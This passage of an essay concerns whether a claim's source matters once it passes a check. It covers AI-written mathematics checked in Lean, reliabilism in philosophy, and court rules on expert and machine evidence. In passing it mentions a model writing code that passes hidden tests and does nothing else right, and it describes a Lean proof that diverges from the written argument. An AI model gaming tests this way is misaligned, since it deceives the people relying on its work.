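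When a result passes a partial check, its source still matters as evidence of whether it is correct. Before calculators, clerks often tested a multiplication by "casting out nines", which compares the remainders when each number is divided by 9. Cole's factors both leave a remainder of 1, and so does their product, so they pass. But if someone swaps two digits and writes the first factor as 193,770,721, it also leaves 1, and the wrong multiplication passes too. The test catches about eight in nine random errors, but none made by someone who knows the test and chooses numbers to pass it. We therefore still need to know whether the calculation came from an honest clerk or a fraud. Similarly, a model that has seen the hidden tests for a program can write code that passes them and does nothing else right.

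### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can now write some proofs in a programming language such as Lean and have a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. If a step is invalid, the computer rejects the proof, whoever or whatever wrote it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results on open problems. According to Infobae, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 per cent. The two percentages are compatible because the results are grouped into 372 families, which can each include several manuscripts besides the main one, and 42 per cent of 372 is about 156.

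OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs.

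All three withdrawals go back to a single mistake, which was among the results with no Lean proof. We would expect this if Lean catches errors, but it is weak evidence that it does. More than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so a single mistake would probably have been among them even if Lean caught no errors. A better reason to trust the checked results is that we know how Lean works.

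The source still matters a great deal for the unchecked manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted such papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. He was judging them partly by who sent them, which makes sense when reading a proof takes days and most proofs from strangers are wrong.

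The checked results don't show that the unchecked ones are reliable, because they aren't a random sample. Some arguments are much easier to write in Lean than others, and a wrong proof can't pass at all. The same is true of the ten results of August, all of which had Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant, but only one with a Lean proof. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first.

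### What a machine check leaves open

A Lean proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. Suppose someone tries to prove that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by asking for two whole numbers whose product is 2^67 − 1. If they forget to require that both numbers be greater than 1, Lean will accept 1 and 2^67 − 1 as a proof. The reader therefore has to check that the formal statement means what it should, but this is far less work than checking the whole argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that, for the August release, a reader had to check twelve formal statements rather than 249 pages.

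Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may not match the one written for people. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0, this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Lean's confirmation of the claim as confirmation of the written argument.

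Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the problem. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. One step in the paper limits the size of a function using four more derivatives (rates of change) than appear in the result. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. In another step, the paper and the Lean proof reach different limits by different arguments.

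These mismatches don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the Lean check is strong evidence that the theorem is true, however the proof was produced, but much weaker evidence that each step in the paper is sound. A mathematician who wants to use one of those steps elsewhere still has to check it.

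Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can check whether two proofs match for every mathematical text, because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous. They rank this task as harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. As with Rice's theorem, this limit doesn't prevent people from comparing two particular texts, as these researchers did.

A Lean proof also contains no record of how it was found. OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes have alleged that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Running the Lean code again can't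 settle that dispute. OpenAI itself says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that credit should reflect how a result was produced, and that claiming human authorship of an AI system's proof would be misleading.

Checking can also be too hard for most people. Few readers could check a new proof as Cole's audience checked his factors. When OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), even mathematicians who say they believe the Navier–Stokes proof have learned little from it, and one complains that the paper "is not written for humans".

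Sometimes outsiders can't check a result at all. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outside mathematicians can judge the claim only by its source, much as a court examines an expert's method when it can't repeat the work. OpenAI's record is useful evidence, but it is mixed, with a Navier–Stokes proof that experts believe and three papers invalidated by a wrong sign.

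## Is a true belief worth more for having been reached in the right way?

Once Cole's audience had checked his multiplication, it no longer mattered how he had found the factors. But a person can hold a true belief for good reasons, for bad ones or by luck, and most people think good reasons are better. It is hard to explain why, since the belief is true in every case.

The question goes back to Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a true opinion about the way. Both will lead travellers to Larissa, so Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless they were tied down. True opinions are just as useful while they last, but they "do not care to stay for long"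 (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924) until their owner ties them down by working out why they are true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road that seems at first to lead the wrong way. A guide with a mere opinion about the road may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows it will carry on. Olsson (2007), in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, argues that true beliefs from a reliable source last longer and so guide action better over time. But a belief can also last for bad reasons. A stubborn guide who guessed the road may never turn back, and a careful one may give up a true belief because of a misleading signpost.

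### The stopped clock

A true belief held for good reasons can still fall short of knowledge. In an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a man looks at a stopped clock, which he thinks is going, at a moment when it happens to be right. Suppose it is three o'clock. The man has a good reason to believe that it is three, since the clock has always kept time before. But most people would say he doesn't know it, because he would have believed the same thing if he had looked at ten past.

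In 1963 Edmund Gettier used counterexamples to challenge the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown is in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true by luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman replied in 1967 that knowledge is true belief with an appropriate cause. On this account Smith's belief isn't knowledge, because Brown's being in Barcelona did not help cause it.

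### Goldman's reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, developed this idea into process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Reliability comes in degrees, and so does justification. Someone who got a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it from far away.

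Goldman doesn't require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. Even good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so he requires only that reasoning produce mostly true beliefs when it starts from true ones. For the conclusion to be justified, the beliefs it starts from must also be justified.

Goldman thinks truth is not enough to make a belief justified. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. A mathematical truth could not have been false, but Nelson's belief in it is still unjustified. By contrast, someone who once had excellent evidence for a belief and has since forgotten that evidence can remain justified without being able to say why. Whether a belief is justified therefore depends on its history, not only on what the person could say for it now.

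Goldman was less sure about an imaginary world in which a benevolent demon makes most wishes come true. Wishful thinking is reliable there, so the beliefs it produces seem to be justified under the theory. He considered accepting that conclusion, or counting only processes that are reliable in our world.

### When is an appeal to origin a fallacy?

Judging a belief by its history may look like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé recalled in 1890 that he had thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Anyone who rejected the structure because it came from a dream would have committed the fallacy, since chemists had by then tested it against the compounds they could make from benzene.

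Goldman's theory doesn't involve this mistake, because it is about whether a person is justified in believing something, not whether the belief is true. Nelson's theorem is true no matter how badly he reasoned.

The origin of a claim can still be evidence about its truth, but only within limits. The dishonest mechanic's report gives a driver no reason to think that the brakes are worn, but concluding from this that they are fine would be a fallacy. By Bayes' rule, the report would be evidence against worn brakes only if the mechanic were more likely to make it when the brakes are sound than when they are worn.

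### Espresso and the swamping problem

Reliabilism explains why people want reliable methods, but it doesn't obviously explain why a true belief is better for having come from one. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compared beliefs to espresso. A reliable espresso machine is good because it makes good espresso, but a good cup tastes just as good if it came from an unreliable machine that happened to work.

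Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
2. If a belief is true, having a reliable origin does not make it more valuable.
3. Therefore, knowledge is worth no more than a true belief with an unreliable origin.

If a belief is true, having been reached by a reliable method seems to add nothing to its value. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Jonathan Kvanvig argued similarly that a beautiful painting is no better for also being likely to be beautiful.

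Goldman and Olsson reply that a chance of something good can add value if it is a chance of something beyond what one already has. A person with $1,000 and a lottery ticket that may win another $1,000 is better off than a person with only the $1,000. Reliability could add value in the same way if it made other true beliefs more likely.

### Does knowledge lead to more true beliefs?

Goldman and Olsson revisit the example of the road to Larissa, adding a car and a navigation system. The road forks twice, and the driver has to choose correctly both times to arrive on time. Suppose a good system is right 95 per cent of the time at each fork, and a broken one picks left or right at random. Both happen to be right at the first fork. A driver with the good system then has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, compared with 50 per cent with the broken one. With five forks still to come, the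 chances would be 77 per cent and 3 per cent.

This advantage depends on four conditions, which Goldman and Olsson say normally hold: similar problems come up again, the method is still available, the person is likely to use it again, and it is reliable for the new problem too. They accept that knowledge has no such advantage at the last fork of the last journey. In their view, "knowledge is more valuable than true belief" is a generalisation like "birds fly", which is true even though some birds can't.

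A more serious difficulty is that the advantage seems to come from the navigation system, not from knowing the way at the first fork. Suppose Anna follows a good system at the first fork, while Ben ignores it and chooses correctly by tossing a coin. Anna knows the way and Ben has only a true belief, but if both use the system at the second fork, each has a 95 per cent chance of being right. Knowing the way at the first fork can still make some difference, since Anna may be more likely to trust the system next time and Ben to toss the coin again. But this knowledge seems more like a sign of a good method than something valuable in its own right.

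Goldman himself prefers another answer, that people come to value reliable processes for their own sake because they usually lead to truth. He and Olsson admit that this doesn't happen with everything useful. Aspirin is good because it cures headaches, but nobody thinks relief from a headache is better for having come from aspirin. It does happen with motives. People value kindness because it leads to kind acts, yet most would also say that helping someone out of kindness is better than giving the same help for show. Goldman's answer may well explain why people prize knowledge, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Goldman and Olsson respond that philosophers have little to go on except such judgements when they ask what is valuable.

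### Credit for getting it right

Ernest Sosa and John Greco compare knowledge to success in a skilled performance. An archer can shoot skilfully and hit the target without hitting it because of skill, as when one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Similarly, the man with the stopped clock reads it competently but gets the time right by luck. On this view, knowledge is true belief reached through ability, and such achievements are valuable for their own sake.

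This answers the espresso argument if a thing's history can make it more valuable. Sometimes it can, since collectors would pay far more for a dress that belonged to Princess Diana than for an exact copy. In *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, Sosa imagines Big Brother brainwashing people into believing everything in an encyclopedia. He argues that this would not be wholly good even if every entry were true. But many people would object to brainwashing whatever it did to their beliefs. A fairer test would be someone who woke up with the same true beliefs after a harmless accident, and it is much less clear that this person would be missing anything of value.

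Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection in 2007. A visitor who has just arrived in Chicago asks the first adult she meets for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city and directs her correctly. She now seems to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. If she does know, knowledge doesn't have to be much of an achievement. Defenders could say that she deserves some credit for choosing a sensible person to ask, but she did far less than the archer.

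Another well-known objection to the view that knowledge is success through ability has become weaker. A driver looks at a real barn in an area where many of the apparent barns are only painted fronts. The driver sees the barn well, so the belief that it is a barn looks like a success through ability, but many philosophers used to deny that it was knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, over 80 per cent of participants in one study said the driver did know.

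### Perhaps knowledge is not worth more

Kvanvig accepts that credit can explain why knowledge is better than a lucky guess, but he challenges others to explain why it is better than a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge. Suppose two travellers each check a different station clock, correctly conclude that it is three o'clock and catch their trains. One clock is working, but the other has stopped. Both travellers have a justified true belief, but only the one who checked the working clock has knowledge. Kvanvig sees nothing valuable in the extra condition that this traveller meets.

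If the travellers look again ten minutes later, the one with the stopped clock will get the wrong time. This suggests that avoiding such luck matters to anyone who will use the same source again, but not to someone who looks only once. Kvanvig, in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, adds that the difficulty extends beyond reliabilism, because combining two valuable things does not always produce something more valuable than either.

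Goldman and Olsson also point out that "know" sometimes means no more than "believe truly". If someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we count everyone who has the information, wherever they got it. In this weak sense, knowledge can't be worth more than true belief.

### Which process produced the belief?

Reliabilism also faces a problem before any question of value arises, because the process that forms a particular belief belongs to many types, and only a type can be right 98 per cent of the time. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman who sees a maple tree through her window. She is at once using her eyes, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the glass). These types differ greatly in reliability, so a reliabilist has to say which one determines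 whether her belief is justified.

Suppose 98 per cent of the clocks people look at are accurate, and a reading counts as right if it is within five minutes of the true time. A stopped clock with hands is then right for 10 minutes in every 12 hours.

| Description of what the man did | How often it gives the right time |
|---|---|
| Read a clock | 98% |
| Read a stopped clock | 1.4% |
| Read a clock that had stopped at three, at three o'clock | 100% |

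All three descriptions are true of the same glance. Picking the one that gives the verdict we already favour would explain nothing. Conee and Feldman compare it to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and deciding what is suitable after seeing which horse won.

Everyday categories are too broad to solve the problem. A quick glance is enough to justify believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has exactly 3,000 leaves. Categories can also be too narrow. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Smith recognises an elm by the notches on a leaf, while Jones counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves like this, anyone who responds to them by believing "that is an elm" will be right. A category that included only those notches and that belief would therefore be perfectly reliable,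 and Jones's belief would be as justified as Smith's.

James Beebe proposed using statistics to pick out a process's type, by separating processes according to every factor that affects how often they yield the truth. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, showed that this either fails to pick out a type or counts a process as reliable whenever its result is true. With the stopped clock, for example, once we take into account both where the hands stopped and what time it is, the process is always right or always wrong.

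In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons gives a more promising answer based on Pylyshyn's idea of an algorithm. Two processes are of the same type if they use the same algorithm and share the same parameters, which are general conditions, such as attention or mood, that affect mental processing according to psychological laws. Recognising a dog and recognising a cat probably use the same algorithm, since brain damage probably couldn't remove one ability without the other. Recognising a dog while drunk uses that algorithm with a different parameter, so it can be less reliable.

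Smith and Jones then belong to different types, because one recognises a shape and the other does superstitious arithmetic. If we count only what happens inside the person, as Goldman does, the stopped clock doesn't change the type. The man read a clock in the ordinary way, so his belief was justified, although he didn't know the time. Most people would give the same verdicts. But psychologists have not yet identified most of the algorithms and parameters, so we often can't use Lyons's answer to tell which beliefs are justified.

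The generality problem is the same difficulty as choosing a level of detail when comparing two processes, since both require deciding which differences to ignore. Colby could compare his list-reversing programs by their loops or by their intermediate lists, whichever suited his purpose. A reliabilist has less freedom, because the same belief can count as justified at one level and unjustified at another. Lyons chooses the finest level at which psychologists find differences that matter, which is close to Pylyshyn's strict standard for process equivalence.

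Weatherson also points out, in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, that it can be unclear which particular process produced a belief, even before we ask what type of process it was. The process behind the man's belief about the time may have begun with his glance at the clock, or years earlier when he learned to trust it. Michael Bishop argues that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, since anyone who defends a belief by saying that it came from a reliable process has to say which process they mean.

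### Reproducing a proof and understanding it

Kvanvig thinks philosophers should pay less attention to knowledge and more to understanding, which requires a grasp of how one's beliefs fit together. Proofs show the difference well. One way to add the numbers from 1 to 100 is to write them in a row, then write them again underneath in reverse order. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows total 10,100 and one row totals 5,050.

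A student could memorise this proof, check every line and know that the answer is 5,050, yet not know how to add the odd numbers from 1 to 99. Someone who understands the proof sees that the columns all have the same total because the numbers go up in equal steps. The odd numbers do too, so they give 50 columns of 100, and the answer is half of 5,000, or 2,500. They can also see that the method won't work for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, whose columns add up to 17, 10, 8, 10 and 17. The first student has a true belief and a sound justification, but can't tell which other sums the method works for.

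Telling the student that the steps have to be equal may not be enough, because a person can be told a fact without being able to use it. J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard give the example of an expert guitarist who tells a beginner exactly how to play a difficult riff. The beginner now knows what to do but still can't play it. Mathematicians who believe OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof but have learned little from it are in a similar position, because they know more about what is true than about how to use the ideas elsewhere.

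Kvanvig argues that understanding, unlike knowledge, can be a matter of luck. Suppose a student picks the one sound textbook from a shelf of books full of errors. Some philosophers would deny that the student gains either knowledge or understanding. Kvanvig's view is more convincing for a proof, since a student who can adapt the proof can also check it, and then it no longer matters which book it came from. But a reader of a history book may see how the events in it fit together and still be unable to tell whether they happened.

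## Why do courts examine the method behind a conclusion?

Courts examine an expert's method because jurors usually can't check the conclusion. If a toxicologist says a chemical caused a worker's cancer, the jurors can't repeat the studies, and nobody can find out whether the worker would have stayed healthy without the chemical. In American federal courts, the judge therefore decides whether the expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the opinion. An opinion that passes this test can still be false, as a justified belief can be in Goldman's account.

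Jurors can't check the toxicologist's conclusion directly, the way Cole's audience checked his factors, so courts have to assess the reliability of the method instead. The method would matter much less if jurors could check the conclusion themselves.

### From Frye to Daubert

At his murder trial in Washington, James Frye wanted the jury to hear that he had passed an early lie-detector test, which measured blood pressure. The judge excluded this evidence, and in 1923 an appeals court upheld the decision because the test had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

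This rule spares judges from evaluating the science themselves, but they still have to choose which field's opinion counts. Polygraph examiners mostly accept lie-detector tests, while psychologists in general are more doubtful. Reliabilists have the same difficulty when they choose which type of process to assess. The rule can also keep out a sound new method until other scientists accept it. According to National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient*, a Florida court was still considering the 1923 standard in 1988, when it first had to decide whether to admit DNA evidence. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use the standard today.

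The Supreme Court abandoned Frye's rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Published studies of patients had not found that the drug caused such defects, but the families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts had rejected this evidence because the experts' approach was not generally accepted. The Supreme Court told judges to consider several factors instead:

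- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it;
- how often it gives wrong answers;
- whether there are standards for using it;
- whether specialists generally accept it.

The Court said that judges must focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who agreed with only part of the decision, worried that it would require judges to become amateur scientists. When the case went back to the appeals court, that court applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again.

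### When the conclusion goes further than the method

The Supreme Court soon qualified the distinction it had drawn between method and conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked for years blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited experiments in which infant mice injected with huge doses of PCBs developed tumours, but of a different kind from his. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony, saying that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another" and that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion".

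Animal experiments are a respectable method, so a judge who looked only at the general method would have found little to object to. The weak step was the inference from those mice to this man, which a judge can't assess without looking at the conclusion. Whether the experts' method was reliable therefore depended on how specifically the judge described it.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to cover experts who rely on skill and experience rather than science. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. An engineer examined the tyre by sight and touch for four signs that the owner had misused it. His rule was that if he found fewer than two, the tyre must have been defective. He found some evidence of all four, but judged it too slight to count. He also couldn't say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. The Court held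 that the trial judge could exclude his testimony, and that judges can adapt the Daubert factors to the kind of expertise involved.

These decisions now shape Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must rest on enough facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A December 2023 amendment clarified that the side offering the expert must persuade the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met. Some judges had been leaving the weaknesses of an expert's method for the jury to consider. Opposing experts can both meet the standard yet contradict each other, in which case the jury has to choose between them.

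### How reliable is a fingerprint match?

Fingerprint comparison is a useful test of the factors because researchers have measured how often examiners are wrong. An examiner compares the ridges in a mark from a crime scene with those in a suspect's print and judges whether both came from the same finger. In a 2011 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs matched. The examiners declared a false match in about 0.1 per cent of comparisons between different fingers, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5 per cent of comparisons between prints of the same finger.

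A 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher rate of false matches, 42 in 995, though some of these may have been clerical errors. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed both studies. After excluding inconclusive answers, it calculated a false-match rate of about 1 in 600 for the 2011 study.

| Daubert factor | Fingerprint comparison |
|---|---|
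| Testing | Researchers have tested examiners on prints from known fingers |
| Review and publication | The 2011 study appeared in a scientific journal |
| Error rate | From about 1 false match in 600 to 1 in 24 |
| Standards | Examiners follow a set procedure, but American laboratories require no fixed number of matching features |
| Acceptance | Very wide among examiners, and American courts have admitted matches for over a century |

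This is a good reason to admit a match as evidence, but not to tell a jury that it is certain. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10 per cent chance that the defendant left the mark, and an examiner would declare a match 90 per cent of the time if the defendant had left it. By Bayes' rule, a match raises the probability to 98 per cent if false matches occur once in 600 comparisons, but only to 71 per cent if they occur once in 24.

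The tests of a method also have to be as hard as the case in which it is used. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI searched its database for a print found on a bag of detonators and wrongly matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A search through millions of prints is likely to turn up a very similar one from the wrong person. Ulery's team allowed for this by choosing non-matching pairs from database searches. Other examiners confirmed the Mayfield match, but those at the FBI knew what the first examiner had concluded, so their agreement was weaker evidence than independent readings would have been.

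Fingerprint examiners can point to the ridges they relied on, but they can't fully explain how they decide that two prints are similar enough. The President's Council argued that only testing examiners on prints whose source is known can establish that such a method is valid. So we already trust some experts mainly because of their measured error rates.

### The Post Office and its computers

English courts have treated computers differently. From the 1980s, a law required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this was impractical for complex systems, and Parliament repealed the law in 1999. Courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

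Around the same time, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in branches across the country. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran it of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison while pregnant in 2010 over a supposed shortfall of about £74,000. Her defence had asked for records of Horizon's known errors but had not received them.

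In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that the original version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by passing a law.

A system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of a rare crime. Suppose that in a year thefts cause shortfalls at 10 of 10,000 branches, and Horizon shows false shortfalls at 20 others. Horizon is correct for about 99.8 per cent of the honest branches, but two thirds of the people suspected because of a shortfall are innocent. A court needs to know how often a shortfall comes from an error rather than a theft, and it can't work that out by presuming that the computer usually works.

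The scandal had other causes besides the presumption. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, and the Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose what it knew. But the presumption made those failures harder to expose, because it required the accused to produce evidence that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on replacing the presumption in criminal cases. It wanted the change to exclude routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

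### A machine's conclusion without an expert

Under Rule 702 of the American federal rules of evidence, an expert who relies on software has to justify using it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to those rules, discusses a case in which a court excluded a patent expert because he couldn't explain how a commercial program had calculated its scores. In a New York case, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court put the same question to Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time.

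Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, doesn't clearly apply when a police officer who isn't an expert presents a program's output. The party offering the output mainly has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can do this by showing that the process behind the output "produces an accurate result". The party only needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the process is accurate, so a judge who thinks a program is probably unreliable may still have to admit its output.

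In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), Karen suspected that someone was taking her post. She mailed her brother an envelope containing an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and it arrived. She then mailed one to herself and traced it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that Karen couldn't explain how an AirTag works, but the appeals court found that her evidence met the low standard of Rule 901(b)(9). Daniel Capra, a law professor and the Advisory Committee's reporter, treats the case as an example of what can go wrong.

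The result seems reasonable, though, since Karen had in effect run a small validation study. The study was weak because it consisted of a single test, which a tracker that worked only half the time would pass half the time.

Some evidence still fails to meet this low standard. In *United States v. Gogic*, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages from an encrypted phone network. They had a certificate that the files came from a European storage device, but no witness who knew how European police had captured and decrypted the messages. The court refused to admit the spreadsheets without more evidence that they were accurate.

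### Proposed Rule 707

In response, the committee proposed Rule 707. Under it, a judge could admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)". The rule would apply where a human giving the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers. The committee's chair, Furman (2025), says in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding the test for experts by offering the machine's output directly.

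Of the 59 written comments the committee summarised, three supported the proposal outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" could cover almost anything, even an email. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that location data and surveillance footage would face new obstacles, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Capra replied that the rule would cover only conclusions that a person would have to be an expert to give. That is a fair reading of the text, but lawyers would still have to argue about which conclusions those are.

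Other critics thought the rule too weak because it seemed to invite parties to offer a machine's opinion without an expert whom the other side could question. Capra answered that parties can already do this with less scrutiny, and compared the rule to a road sign that says "Go Back". He hoped the rule would lead parties to find an expert, so that nobody would need to use it.

The Department of Justice argued that the rule was premature and judges could already deal with the few cases that arise. It pointed to Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice. Capra replied that judges applying Rule 403 generally have to assume the jury will believe the evidence, so they can't use it to exclude evidence for being unreliable. Federal public defenders supported the new rule and said police witnesses were already presenting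 the results of software they couldn't explain.

Few reported cases involve the problem, which supports the department's position. But a defendant who has no information about a program may never challenge it, and then no court rules on its reliability. Horizon's errors took years to come to light for partly similar reasons.

Capra prepared three new versions for the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026. They replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required advance notice. They differed over whether an expert would always have to vouch for the system, and whether the other side could cross-examine that expert at trial. The committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the Standing Committee, which oversees it, sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that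 any version would need more than three years to take effect.

The committee held expert panels on the subject in Boston on 15 October. According to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026), the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

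Neither version would clearly have covered Horizon. Its accounts were not produced by AI, and Capra says that the original rule doesn't cover routine compilations of data either. Some comments proposed distinguishing machines that measure from machines that infer, but Horizon's figures looked like measurements and were still wrong.

### Hearsay, disclosure and Ontario's proposals

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin favours applying the rule against hearsay to machine outputs. That rule generally excludes a statement made outside the courtroom if a party offers it to prove that it is true. One reason is that nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement, so a computer's output doesn't count as hearsay. If the rule covered machines, courts would exclude their outputs unless an exception applied.

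This would shift the burden to the party that wants to use the output, but one exception admits records that a business keeps routinely, unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. Horizon's accounts might well have qualified, in which case sub-postmasters would again have needed evidence of errors they couldn't see.

It is also unclear what cross-examination would mean here. Capra says the hearsay rule can't regulate these systems because a machine can't be cross-examined. Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested Rule 707, points out that many AI systems can answer questions about their output. However, their answers may not describe what produced the output.

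Ontario has concentrated on disclosure. In 2025, its Civil Rules Committee consulted on a definition of AI, requirements for parties who offer AI-generated evidence, a way to challenge the authenticity of that evidence, and a process for AI outputs in expert reports. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), the proposals would require parties to disclose the system, how its developers trained it and the prompts. If the other side challenged the evidence as fabricated or altered, the party offering it would have to show that its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect.

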